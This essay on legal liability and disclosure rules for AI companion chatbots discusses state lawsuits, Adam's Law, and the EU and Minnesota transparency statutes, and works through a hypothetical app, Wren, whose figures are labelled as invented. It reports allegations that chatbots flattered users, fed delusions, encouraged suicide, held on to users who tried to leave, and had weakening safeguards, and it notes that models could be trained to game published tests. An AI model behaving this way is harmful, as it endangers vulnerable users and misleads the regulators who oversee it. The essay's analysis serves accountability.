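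Adam's Law bases the maximum penalty on the number of children affected. If all 10,000 users were children, the maximum for one violation would be $50 million for negligence and $150 million for an intentional violation. This method works for a missing notice but is hard to apply to a false document. If an operator left a serious harm out of its risk assessment, it could argue that an internal file affected no children, while a prosecutor could argue that it affected every child who used the chatbot.

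According to the enacted text in GovBuddy, families can sue under the act over the crisis protocol, the notices, the default settings and the limits on what a chatbot may say to a child, but not over a false risk assessment, an empty safety policy or a missing audit. They must also show actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. An earlier draft would also have let public prosecutors seek punitive damages, according to a California Legislature analysis.

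### When safety claims mislead

Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing test, a company deceives consumers if a statement or omission is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. Most states have similar laws. An omission counts when it makes the company's other statements misleading. For example, a company might say that its chatbot refers users in crisis to a hotline but leave out that it often fails to do so in long conversations.

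Eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, using the same lawyers and much of the same wording. The states' main allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and fed delusions. They say the 12+ or 13+ age rating that OpenAI claimed for its app was part of a façade of safety. They also argue that sycophancy and imitated emotion show that OpenAI is working to make users dependent.

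Florida sued in June over similar concerns. Texas followed in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. These are all still allegations.

The claim about dependence will probably be harder to prove than the one about safety, which concerns OpenAI's public statements to parents. There is no such public account of what OpenAI intended when it trained a flattering model.

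Lawsuits over safety claims could also lead companies to say less about safety. A competitor that never promised safety has made fewer statements that the states can use against it, even if its chatbot is less safe. A statute that requires every provider to disclose the same facts would remove that advantage.

OpenAI and its competitors had some warning of these suits. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies that sycophantic outputs might already break state law. The later lawsuits rest partly on that theory.

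The Federal Trade Commission has moved more slowly. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character.AI's owner, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they make money from engagement, how they test companions for harm, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. A good design disclosure would answer much the same questions. The commission issued the orders to study the industry, so it didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, and the companies' answers go to the commission instead of to users. It doesn't appear to have published any findings. Its comparable study of social media and video companies took almost four years.

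### Italy's fine on the maker of Replika

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data and that its privacy notice was inadequate. Luka also had no working age check, although it said it excluded minors.

The fine was therefore partly for a poor disclosure and partly for a claim about minors that the company did nothing to make true. But the disclosure concerned personal data, and a company could describe perfectly how it stores a user's conversations without telling her which features keep her talking. Data-protection law would help her more if she asked for a copy of what a companion has recorded about her, since it gives Europeans a right to see their own data. The copy would not show whether her experience was typical, because it would leave out other users' behavior.

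### What an injured user has to prove

A failure-to-warn claim doesn't depend on a statute that required a notice. In California, an injured user must broadly show four things:

- The maker knew of the risk, or could have known of it from the science available at the time.
- The risk was substantial when people used the product in a foreseeable way.
- Ordinary users would not have recognised it.
- The missing warning was a substantial factor in the harm.

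If she argues negligence, she must also show that a reasonable company would have warned her.

Adam Raine died in April 2025. OpenAI disclosed that August that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but the disclosure doesn't show that the company knew this while he was using ChatGPT. His parents would need internal records from before his death, or evidence that the testing methods of the time would have revealed the problem.

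In a case about the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The case concerns harm to people other than the user, and courts are usually more willing to find that a company owes a warning to its own users.

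A knife maker doesn't have to warn people that knives are sharp. A chatbot company could similarly argue that it doesn't have to warn users that a chatbot is not a person and can be wrong, because everyone knows this. But few users would guess that safeguards that worked at the start of a conversation may fail hours later.

The last point may be the hardest. A provider could cite the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which warnings about flattery barely changed its influence. A family could answer with the experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which more specific disclosures worked far better. Neither experiment tested people in a crisis. When the user is a child, the family may do better to argue that the parents would have acted on a warning. A 16-year-old might ignore a warning about long conversations, but his mother might read it and take his phone away at night. Some states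 also presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, so the company must prove otherwise.

Because causation is so uncertain, families tend to challenge the design as well. If a safer design would have prevented the harm, it doesn't matter whether anyone would have read a warning. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges both a defective design and a failure to warn. It brings each claim under both strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and negligence.

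Strict liability applies to products, but judges disagree about whether software is a product. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), a judge rejected product liability claims against social media companies but let a negligence claim continue. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A claim about a missing warning fits reasonably well as a defect claim if the warning would have described how the app behaves.

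### How a risk assessment can help both sides

Suppose Wren's maker publishes a risk assessment showing that one user in 20 found it hard to stop using Wren after a month with the warmer voice. Karim later sues, saying he lost his job because he was up talking to Wren every night. The dated assessment proves that the company knew of the risk and when. Without it, Karim might spend two years trying to get the same finding from the company's files.

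The company can also use the document to argue that it told people about the risk and took reasonable care by offering a plainer voice. How well this works depends on where the warning appeared. If the figure was on page 30 of a document that Wren never mentioned to its users, a jury could decide that the company knew about the danger and did not really warn Karim. If Wren showed him the figure when he chose the voice, his claim that it failed to warn him would be much weaker, though he could still argue that the design was defective.

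If the company had never run the trial, Karim would have to show that the company could have learned of the risk from other people's research. Ignorance isn't a complete defence, but without the trial he would lack the most damaging evidence against the company.

California's requirement for a risk assessment makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about a risk. A family that sues can ask the court to order the company to hand over the assessment, even if the company has kept it private. Adam's Law also states that its requirements don't relieve an operator of duties under other laws. An operator therefore can't use the act to block claims under those laws, as tobacco companies used the federal law on cigarette labels. It can still show a jury its careful assessment as evidence that it behaved reasonably.

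### The Garcia and Raine cases

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that long, intimate conversations with the company's chatbots led her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, to die by suicide. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. No jury decided whether Character.AI should have warned her or her son.

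The Raines' case against OpenAI continues. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT, including theirs. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death.

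Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen such lawsuits by late July, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. On 1 December, the families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco and learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026).

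A federal court may separately consider whether OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's risks, as the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026, a judge refused to pause the case while state courts dealt with a related one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

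Settlements can compensate families sooner, but they usually keep the company's internal records private. YouTube settled a case in June 2026, ahead of the second California trial over harm to children from social media (Claims Journal, *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children*, 2026). If OpenAI settles with the Raines, other users may never learn what it knew in April 2025 about long conversations.

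### When the company runs out of money

Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in 2023. On 12 October 2026, the company announced that it had filed for bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Two days later, 40 attorneys general intervened. They had been investigating the company and had found potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) describes their concern that a buyer could reverse the company's limits on minors, which are voluntary. By November, attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, DC, were opposing the terms on which the company planned to sell users'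 data, including children's private conversations, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026).

Bankruptcy doesn't generally stop a state from enforcing its laws, but the state can't simply collect fines ahead of the company's other creditors. Fines are therefore a weak threat to a companion app that is close to failing. A court order that binds any buyer would protect users better. The attorneys general have also reserved the right to challenge any sale that lacks protections.

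### Who would notice a false disclosure?

Anyone can open an app and see whether it shows an identity notice. If a company says that its chatbot answers 92% of medication questions correctly, a researcher can repeat the test, provided the company names the questions and the version it used. But if Wren's maker says that its evening messages have no effect on people who are trying to quit, only someone with access to its records can check. An empty disclosure such as "We take emotional wellbeing seriously" is even harder to challenge, because it contains nothing that a researcher could test.

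Auditors can see the most, but under Adam's Law an operator may make them read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. The lead auditor may have to certify the report under penalty of perjury, depending on whether a separate bill on AI auditors becomes law.

The findings then reach the attorney general through the company, in a summary that one of its officers confirms is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. If the summary omits the main problem, the attorney general may have no cause to demand the full report. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly also relies on the company, because the operator would publish its own summary without confidential or proprietary information.

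The operator also chooses and pays the auditor. California forbids making the payment depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired two years later still has a reason to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with factories in Gujarat, India. When a central fund paid auditors and assigned them to factories at random, the auditors reported pollution more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Adam's Law would not prevent an operator from picking a lenient firm.

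Incident reports come from people who saw what happened. Operators must accept them under Adam's Law, and California's attorney general must open a complaints system for consumers by January 2028. These reports can reveal a failure nobody had tested for, but they can't show how common it is. If 200 families report that an AI companion begged their child to stay, there may have been 300 such cases or 300,000. Still, the complaints could give the attorney general the cause needed to demand an audit report.

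Adam's Law also requires an operator to keep the relevant records for at least three years if it knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. Without those records, a family would depend on the evidence left on the child's phone.

Researchers can measure rates for replies, as Huang and colleagues did, but not for attachment. The draft of Adam's Law would have given them anonymised, aggregated audit data, but legislators dropped the idea. That data might have exposed weak safeguards, but it probably wouldn't have shown which features made children dependent.

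Employees may be the only people who know that a disclosure is false. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states' complaints against OpenAI refer to several whistleblowers and internal watchdogs. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but an engineer who knows that Wren's messages draw back people trying to quit has no such danger to report. The state's general whistleblower law protects her if she tells the authorities about conduct she reasonably believes is illegal. If the law required Wren's maker to disclose the effect truthfully, hiding it would be a violation she could report. Without such a duty, the company could accuse her of leaking a trade secret.

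## How could a disclosure duty be written so that it works?

An engineer can report Wren's maker for lying about Wren's evening messages only if the law required the company to describe them specifically enough that the description could be false. Legislators can borrow some of the wording from a model chatbot bill that advocacy groups published in January 2026, and from European Union and Minnesota laws that already require social media platforms to explain how they rank content. Minnesota also requires the platforms to publish how heavily people use them.

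### Coverage and triggers

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) defines a chatbot as any automated system that generates information "in a manner that simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation". Its three authors work for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The definition has no exemption for small companies or customer service, so a bakery that takes cake orders through a chatbot would have to assess it for risks of harm every month.

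If a law instead covered only chatbots "marketed as companions", it would miss ChatGPT, and Wren's maker could avoid it by calling Wren a journaling app. A better law would require an identity notice on every chatbot, but require disclosures about attachment only for chatbots that will hold an open-ended personal conversation. An investigator can test this by telling the cake bot about her divorce. If it answers that it can only help with orders, the bakery only has to give the identity notice.

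The drafter must also decide what triggers a disclosure. If the duty applies when a provider "knows that a feature encourages emotional dependence", the provider can avoid it by not investigating. If it applies to "any feature that may increase engagement", the provider has to report even faster replies and a larger font, and can hide the evening messages among these minor items.

Basing the duty on a list of features avoids both problems. The list could include memory across conversations, unprompted messages, login streaks, simulated feelings and attempts to prolong a goodbye. A provider that offered any of these would have the duty, whatever it knew about their effects. For behavior that a model learns in training, legislators could adapt requirements from the design code by Huang and colleagues, such as the rule that a chatbot shouldn't present itself as a replacement for human company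 when a user is distressed. The 26 models they tested broke that rule in 63% of the relevant checks.

### What the provider has to disclose

The People-First Chatbot Bill relies more on bans than on disclosure. Winters and colleagues revised it in June 2026, and the table compares the two versions.

| Duty | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users | The chatbot is not human: before its first reply, every hour, and whenever they ask | The same |
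| Ask adults | Separate consent before training models on their chats | The same |
| Assess | "Risks of harm to users", without a definition | Deaths, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use |
| Publish | Information about the chatbot, monthly | Information about the risk assessment, at least quarterly |
| Never do | Imply that replies come from a licensed professional, promise confidentiality, sell chats or use them for advertising | The same |
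| Never do beyond what a user's request needs | Profile her personality or behavior | Profile her emotions or vulnerabilities |
| Never do to minors | Train models on their chats | The same, or leave on a feature that creates an unreasonable risk of the harms listed above |

The identity notice is the only statement about the product that the bill requires inside a conversation. It must be in the user's language and at least as large as any other text on the screen. Karim would therefore be told every hour that Wren is an AI, but the bill itself doesn't require anyone to tell him about the evening messages.

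The public report might include them, but both versions let the state's attorney general decide what it contains. This makes the form easy to update, but until the attorney general writes the rules, a provider could publish "We assessed our chatbot and took appropriate steps" and claim to have complied.

The June version improves the definitions. It defines compulsive use as persistent use that significantly affects activities such as sleeping or working, and emotional dependence as relying on a chatbot as "a primary source of emotional support or social connection". A provider could measure both with a survey. But a housebound man whose AI companion is his main source of emotional support would count as dependent even if he were better off for it, so a provider should report how many users are dependent without presenting every case as harm.

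Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the design of their feeds, but it doesn't cover private chats. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that platforms' terms and conditions must describe the main parameters of the systems that suggest or prioritise content, and how important each one is. If users can change the parameters, the control must be directly and easily accessible.

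Under similar wording, Wren's maker might write, "Wren's replies depend on your messages, your history and our quality standards," which is true of almost any companion app. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) repeats a common criticism of Article 27, that a few vague sentences in the terms of service hardly educate or empower anyone.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires platforms to disclose specific numbers. They must publish how much time people spend on the platform at eight points between the 10th and 99.9th percentiles. The 99th percentile, which only 1% of accounts exceed, shows heavy use that an average hides. Platforms must also publish how many notifications they send in each hour between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., and describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users.

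This is much closer to what Karim needs, but a chatbot law shouldn't copy it word for word. The percentiles cover all account holders, including people who left years ago. If 90% of accounts are dormant, the 95th percentile of all accounts is only the median for active users. The law also leaves unclear whether time spent means minutes per day or per month.

The rule on experiments also has gaps. A company could stay just below the threshold by testing a feature on two groups of 499 people, and still have a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations. Above the threshold, it has to report only the results on how people engage with certain content, such as posts they consider low quality, so it could leave out a finding that late-night notifications made people sleep less.

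For a chatbot, the drafter could write: "For each listed feature, the provider must state what happened to users with and without it in the latest experiment, how many people took part and when. If the provider has run no experiment, it must state: 'We have not tested this feature.'" Few companies would want that sentence next to a feature they promote, so the duty would give them a reason to run an experiment.

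### Have the platform laws changed anything?

The best evidence that Article 27 has had an effect concerns its rule on user controls. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because people couldn't easily choose and keep a feed that wasn't based on profiling. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court found that Meta had breached Article 27 by not making the option easily accessible, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) reports that Meta changed its interface for Dutch users in January 2026. Meta appealed, but Bits of Freedom won again in March, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026).

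The case didn't test whether Meta's explanation of its feed helped anyone. Indirect evidence comes from an older EU rule that requires platforms to explain their rankings to the businesses that sell through them. *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (2023) cites research for the European Commission in which over half of those businesses saw no improvement in transparency, even though Amazon, Facebook and Google had made changes. Businesses have money at stake, so ordinary users probably get even less from such explanations.

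The Commission has also begun to enforce the explanation duty. It listed Article 27 among the suspected breaches when it opened proceedings against AliExpress in March 2024. In June 2025, the shopping platform made binding commitments, including on the transparency of its recommendations (Chapman, 2025, *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*). In February 2026, the Commission began investigating the retailer Shein over addictive design and opaque recommendations. These cases show that regulators take the duty seriously, but they don't show that it has improved users' understanding.

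Minnesota's law took effect on 1 July 2025, a day after NetChoice sued to block it. According to MediaPost's *Minnesota Delays Enforcing Social Media 'Manipulation' Law*, the state agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members, which include Google, Meta and Snap, until the court rules on the group's request for an injunction. The judge doesn't appear to have ruled yet. NetChoice's later suit against Minnesota concerns only the warning labels.

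Legislators kept all five disclosure requirements when they amended the law in 2026. From July 2027, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111* also requires platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages. But as long as the largest companies face no enforcement, no one can tell from the law whether publishing percentiles changes what platforms do.

### Cost and vagueness

NetChoice objects that nobody can tell what Minnesota means by "the quality of content", according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*. NetChoice has a point, since two platforms could assess quality in opposite ways. Project DISCO's *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark* also warned that the original bill's broad language would confuse businesses. The remedy is to require counts wherever possible, such as "minutes per day at the 95th percentile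 of people who used the chatbot this month", because they leave a company little to interpret.

NetChoice (2025) argues that the law demands data on users worldwide and creates a burden far beyond Minnesota. A state could accept figures for its own residents, although these would be less reliable for a small app. Calculating percentiles costs little for a company that already records when people use its product, but describing every experiment would be expensive for a large company, which can run thousands a year. A chatbot law could require descriptions only of experiments on the listed features and give small companies a shorter form.

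NetChoice also considers ranking algorithms trade secrets. Minnesota makes platforms explain how they weigh signals, which does reveal something about the method. A chatbot law could avoid revealing the method by requiring providers to disclose only a feature's measured effects.

Ravi Iyer, who co-wrote the design code by Huang and colleagues, defends the Minnesota law as a first step towards accountability in an industry that competes for children's attention. But in *Surgeon General wants social media limits*, Iyer (2024) also discusses future bills that would ban infinite scroll and aggressive notifications for minors, so he doesn't treat disclosure as a substitute for changing the product.

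### Audience, timing and updates

If a law requires providers to publish information "on the provider's website", Karim won't see it while he talks to Wren. If it requires them to give "all relevant information to each user", he'll get a document that he closes unread. The law needs to require separate texts for users, the public and the regulator, all based on the same records. Otherwise, the company could report a worrying figure to the regulator and give users only a reassuring description.

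The timing of a disclosure should depend on what it explains. An hourly notice suits someone who may have forgotten that he is talking to an AI, but it is a poor way to explain the AI's memory. A notice shown before the user activates a feature never reaches people whose app came with the feature switched on. The explanation of Wren's evening messages could appear beneath the first message and then once a month, next to the switch that stops them.

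If updates are due on a fixed schedule, companies may republish old text with a new date. The January version of the People-First Chatbot Bill required monthly reports, yet a single trial of users' attachment can take a month. Requiring an update "after any material change" lets the provider decide what is material, and OpenAI misjudged that with its April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users. Providers could instead report every quarter and repeat a standard set of tests before each model update, publishing a correction if any result worsens by more than a set amount.

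Companies could train their models to pass those tests, so the regulator should keep some questions private. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026, months before Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came out. These two models did best on both the published messages and the conversations the researchers kept private, so their good results don't come only from familiarity with the questions.

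### Testing the notice and checking the figures

A requirement for "clear and conspicuous" language usually leaves a lawyer to decide whether a notice is adequate. A company could meet even a stricter-sounding rule, such as "At least 80% of users must understand the notice", by recruiting graduates and asking them whether Wren is an AI. The regulator should write the question itself, such as "Which users do Wren's evening messages mostly bring back?", and have the company ask randomly chosen users, with extra people from among the heaviest users.

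The sample also has to be large enough. If 80% of all users understand a notice, a test of 200 people could easily give a result from 74% to 86%. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to about 78% to 82%. Other outcomes matter too, so the company should also compare people who see the notice with people who don't, and record whether they change their settings, use the app less or feel more alone.

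An auditor must then check the figures. If the law requires only "an independent audit", the auditor may confirm only that a document exists. If it says that the attorney general "may inspect records", years may pass without an inspection. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) shows how much audits can vary under the Digital Services Act. YouTube's auditors compared its recommendations before and after changing the settings. TikTok's auditors said they couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether its settings had worked throughout the period. The study also found that these audits leave out how users experience the controls.

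A chatbot law should have the regulator assign the auditor and require the provider to keep the counts behind its figures. If the auditor can't verify a figure, the public statement should mark it as unverified. Someone should also try to use each control on an ordinary phone.

The penalties need equally careful wording. California's SB 243 leaves open whether a missing notice counts as one violation or hundreds. The June version of the People-First Chatbot Bill solves this by letting an injured user recover $5,000 in total for all violations of its section on notices and professional claims, or her actual damages, whichever is greater. But only public authorities can sue over a false risk report itself.

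That version also makes providers liable for injuries their chatbots cause, even if they took all reasonable care. A company that would be liable anyway has somewhat less reason to avoid finding out about a risk.

### A worked disclosure for Wren

Suppose Wren has 400,000 adult users a month, and its maker prepares its first disclosure in November 2026. All the figures for Wren here are invented. The company drafts a three-sentence notice for users:

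> Wren is an AI. It can make mistakes, so please use it thoughtfully. Some features help make your conversations more engaging.

Its public statement fits on one page:

> *Wren's limitations and effects on users, November 2026 (all figures invented)*
>
> *Limitations.* Wren sometimes gives wrong answers about medicines. In October, it got 12 of 100 test questions wrong. We have tested it only in English. In a crisis, Wren directs people to appropriate support. *Features that may encourage attachment.* Wren remembers your conversations until you delete them. We have not tested whether memory makes people more attached. Wren uses a warm voice unless you choose the plain one. In a four-week trial, some people found the warm voice harder to leave. Wren sends you a message at eight every evening, and when you say goodnight, it may suggest another topic. *A trade-off.* We considered sending evening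 messages only to people who ask for them. After weighing the effects on our community, we kept them on for everyone because most people enjoy them. You can easily turn them off.

The file for the regulator is longer. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, propose "relational impact assessments" for such products because, they argue, existing AI frameworks treat every conversation with an AI as the use of a tool. Wren's file would cover similar ground, with these invented entries:

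- **Tests:** every question, reply and model version behind the published results, including 200 long conversations in which the user hinted at suicide.
- **Use:** 30 minutes a day at the median, 150 at the 90th percentile and 380 at the 99th, among people who opened Wren that month. Karim's two and a half hours put him at the 90th percentile.
- **Voice trial:** 2,000 people used each voice for four weeks. Afterwards, 100 people with the warm voice and 40 with the plain one said that they found it hard to stop.
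- **Evening messages:** a four-week trial with 40,000 people, half of whom got no messages.
- **The decision:** the company expected to lose a tenth of its subscribers if it sent messages only on request.
- **Disagreement:** "Some staff raised concerns, which we addressed."
- **Dependence:** "We monitor for signs of dependence and respond appropriately."

Before the message trial, the company had asked everyone whether they were trying to use Wren less. The table gives the invented results.

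| Users | People in each group | Evenings they chatted, with messages | Evenings they chatted, without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to use Wren less | 2,000 | 61% | 43% |
| Everyone else | 18,000 | 51% | 50% |

On an average evening, the messages bring back 360 people who are trying to cut down (18% of 2,000) and 180 others (1% of 18,000). Two thirds of the people they bring back are trying to use Wren less. If the company reported only the average for all users, evening use would seem to rise from 49.3% to 52%, which looks harmless.

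### Replacing the empty lines

Some lines in the draft are already specific enough to check, such as the medication result and the admission that the company hasn't tested memory. But Wren's maker could have written the lines in the left-hand column below without knowing anything about its product. The figures in the replacements are also invented.

| Empty line | Replacement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
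| "It can make mistakes, so please use it thoughtfully." | "In long test conversations about suicide, Wren failed to give a crisis line 18 times out of 200." | Repeat the test |
| "Some features help make your conversations more engaging." | "Wren's evening messages mostly bring back people who are trying to use it less." | Recalculate from the trial records |
| "Wren takes crises seriously and directs people to appropriate support." | "Wren failed to give a crisis line in 4 of 200 short test conversations and 18 of 200 long ones." | Repeat both tests |
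| "Some people found the warm voice harder to leave." | "After four weeks, 5% of people with the warm voice found it hard to stop, compared with 2% with the plain voice." | Inspect the survey answers |
| "When you say goodnight, it may suggest another topic." | "Wren tried to continue the conversation after 90 of 200 test goodbyes." | Say goodnight 200 times |
| "We kept them on for everyone because most people enjoy them." | "We kept them on because we expected to lose a tenth of our subscribers. People trying to use Wren less are worse off." | Compare with the decision record and trial |
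| "You can easily turn them off." | "You can turn them off with two taps from any evening message." | Count the taps |
| "Some staff raised concerns, which we addressed." | "Two of the five people on the safety team wanted the messages off by default and still do." | Interview the team in private |
| "We monitor for signs of dependence and respond appropriately." | "In October, 240 of 5,000 surveyed users said they couldn't cut down. We offered them the plain voice, and 61 accepted." | Inspect the survey and settings records |

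With the new lines, the notice for users still has three sentences:

> Wren is an AI. In long test conversations about suicide, it failed to give a crisis line 18 times out of 200, so call or text 988 if you are in danger. Its evening messages mostly bring back people who are trying to use it less, and you can turn them off here.

A company could still choose 200 easy conversations, so the regulator should supply at least some of the 200. The second sentence also needs testing before every user sees it. It might lead someone in danger to call a crisis line, or make them less willing to tell anyone, including Wren, how they feel.

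The third sentence would give Karim the information he has lacked, when he can act on it. It might also embarrass Wren's maker into sending the messages only to people who ask for them. The company would then lose subscribers, but the change would help people who are trying to quit, including those who never read the notice.
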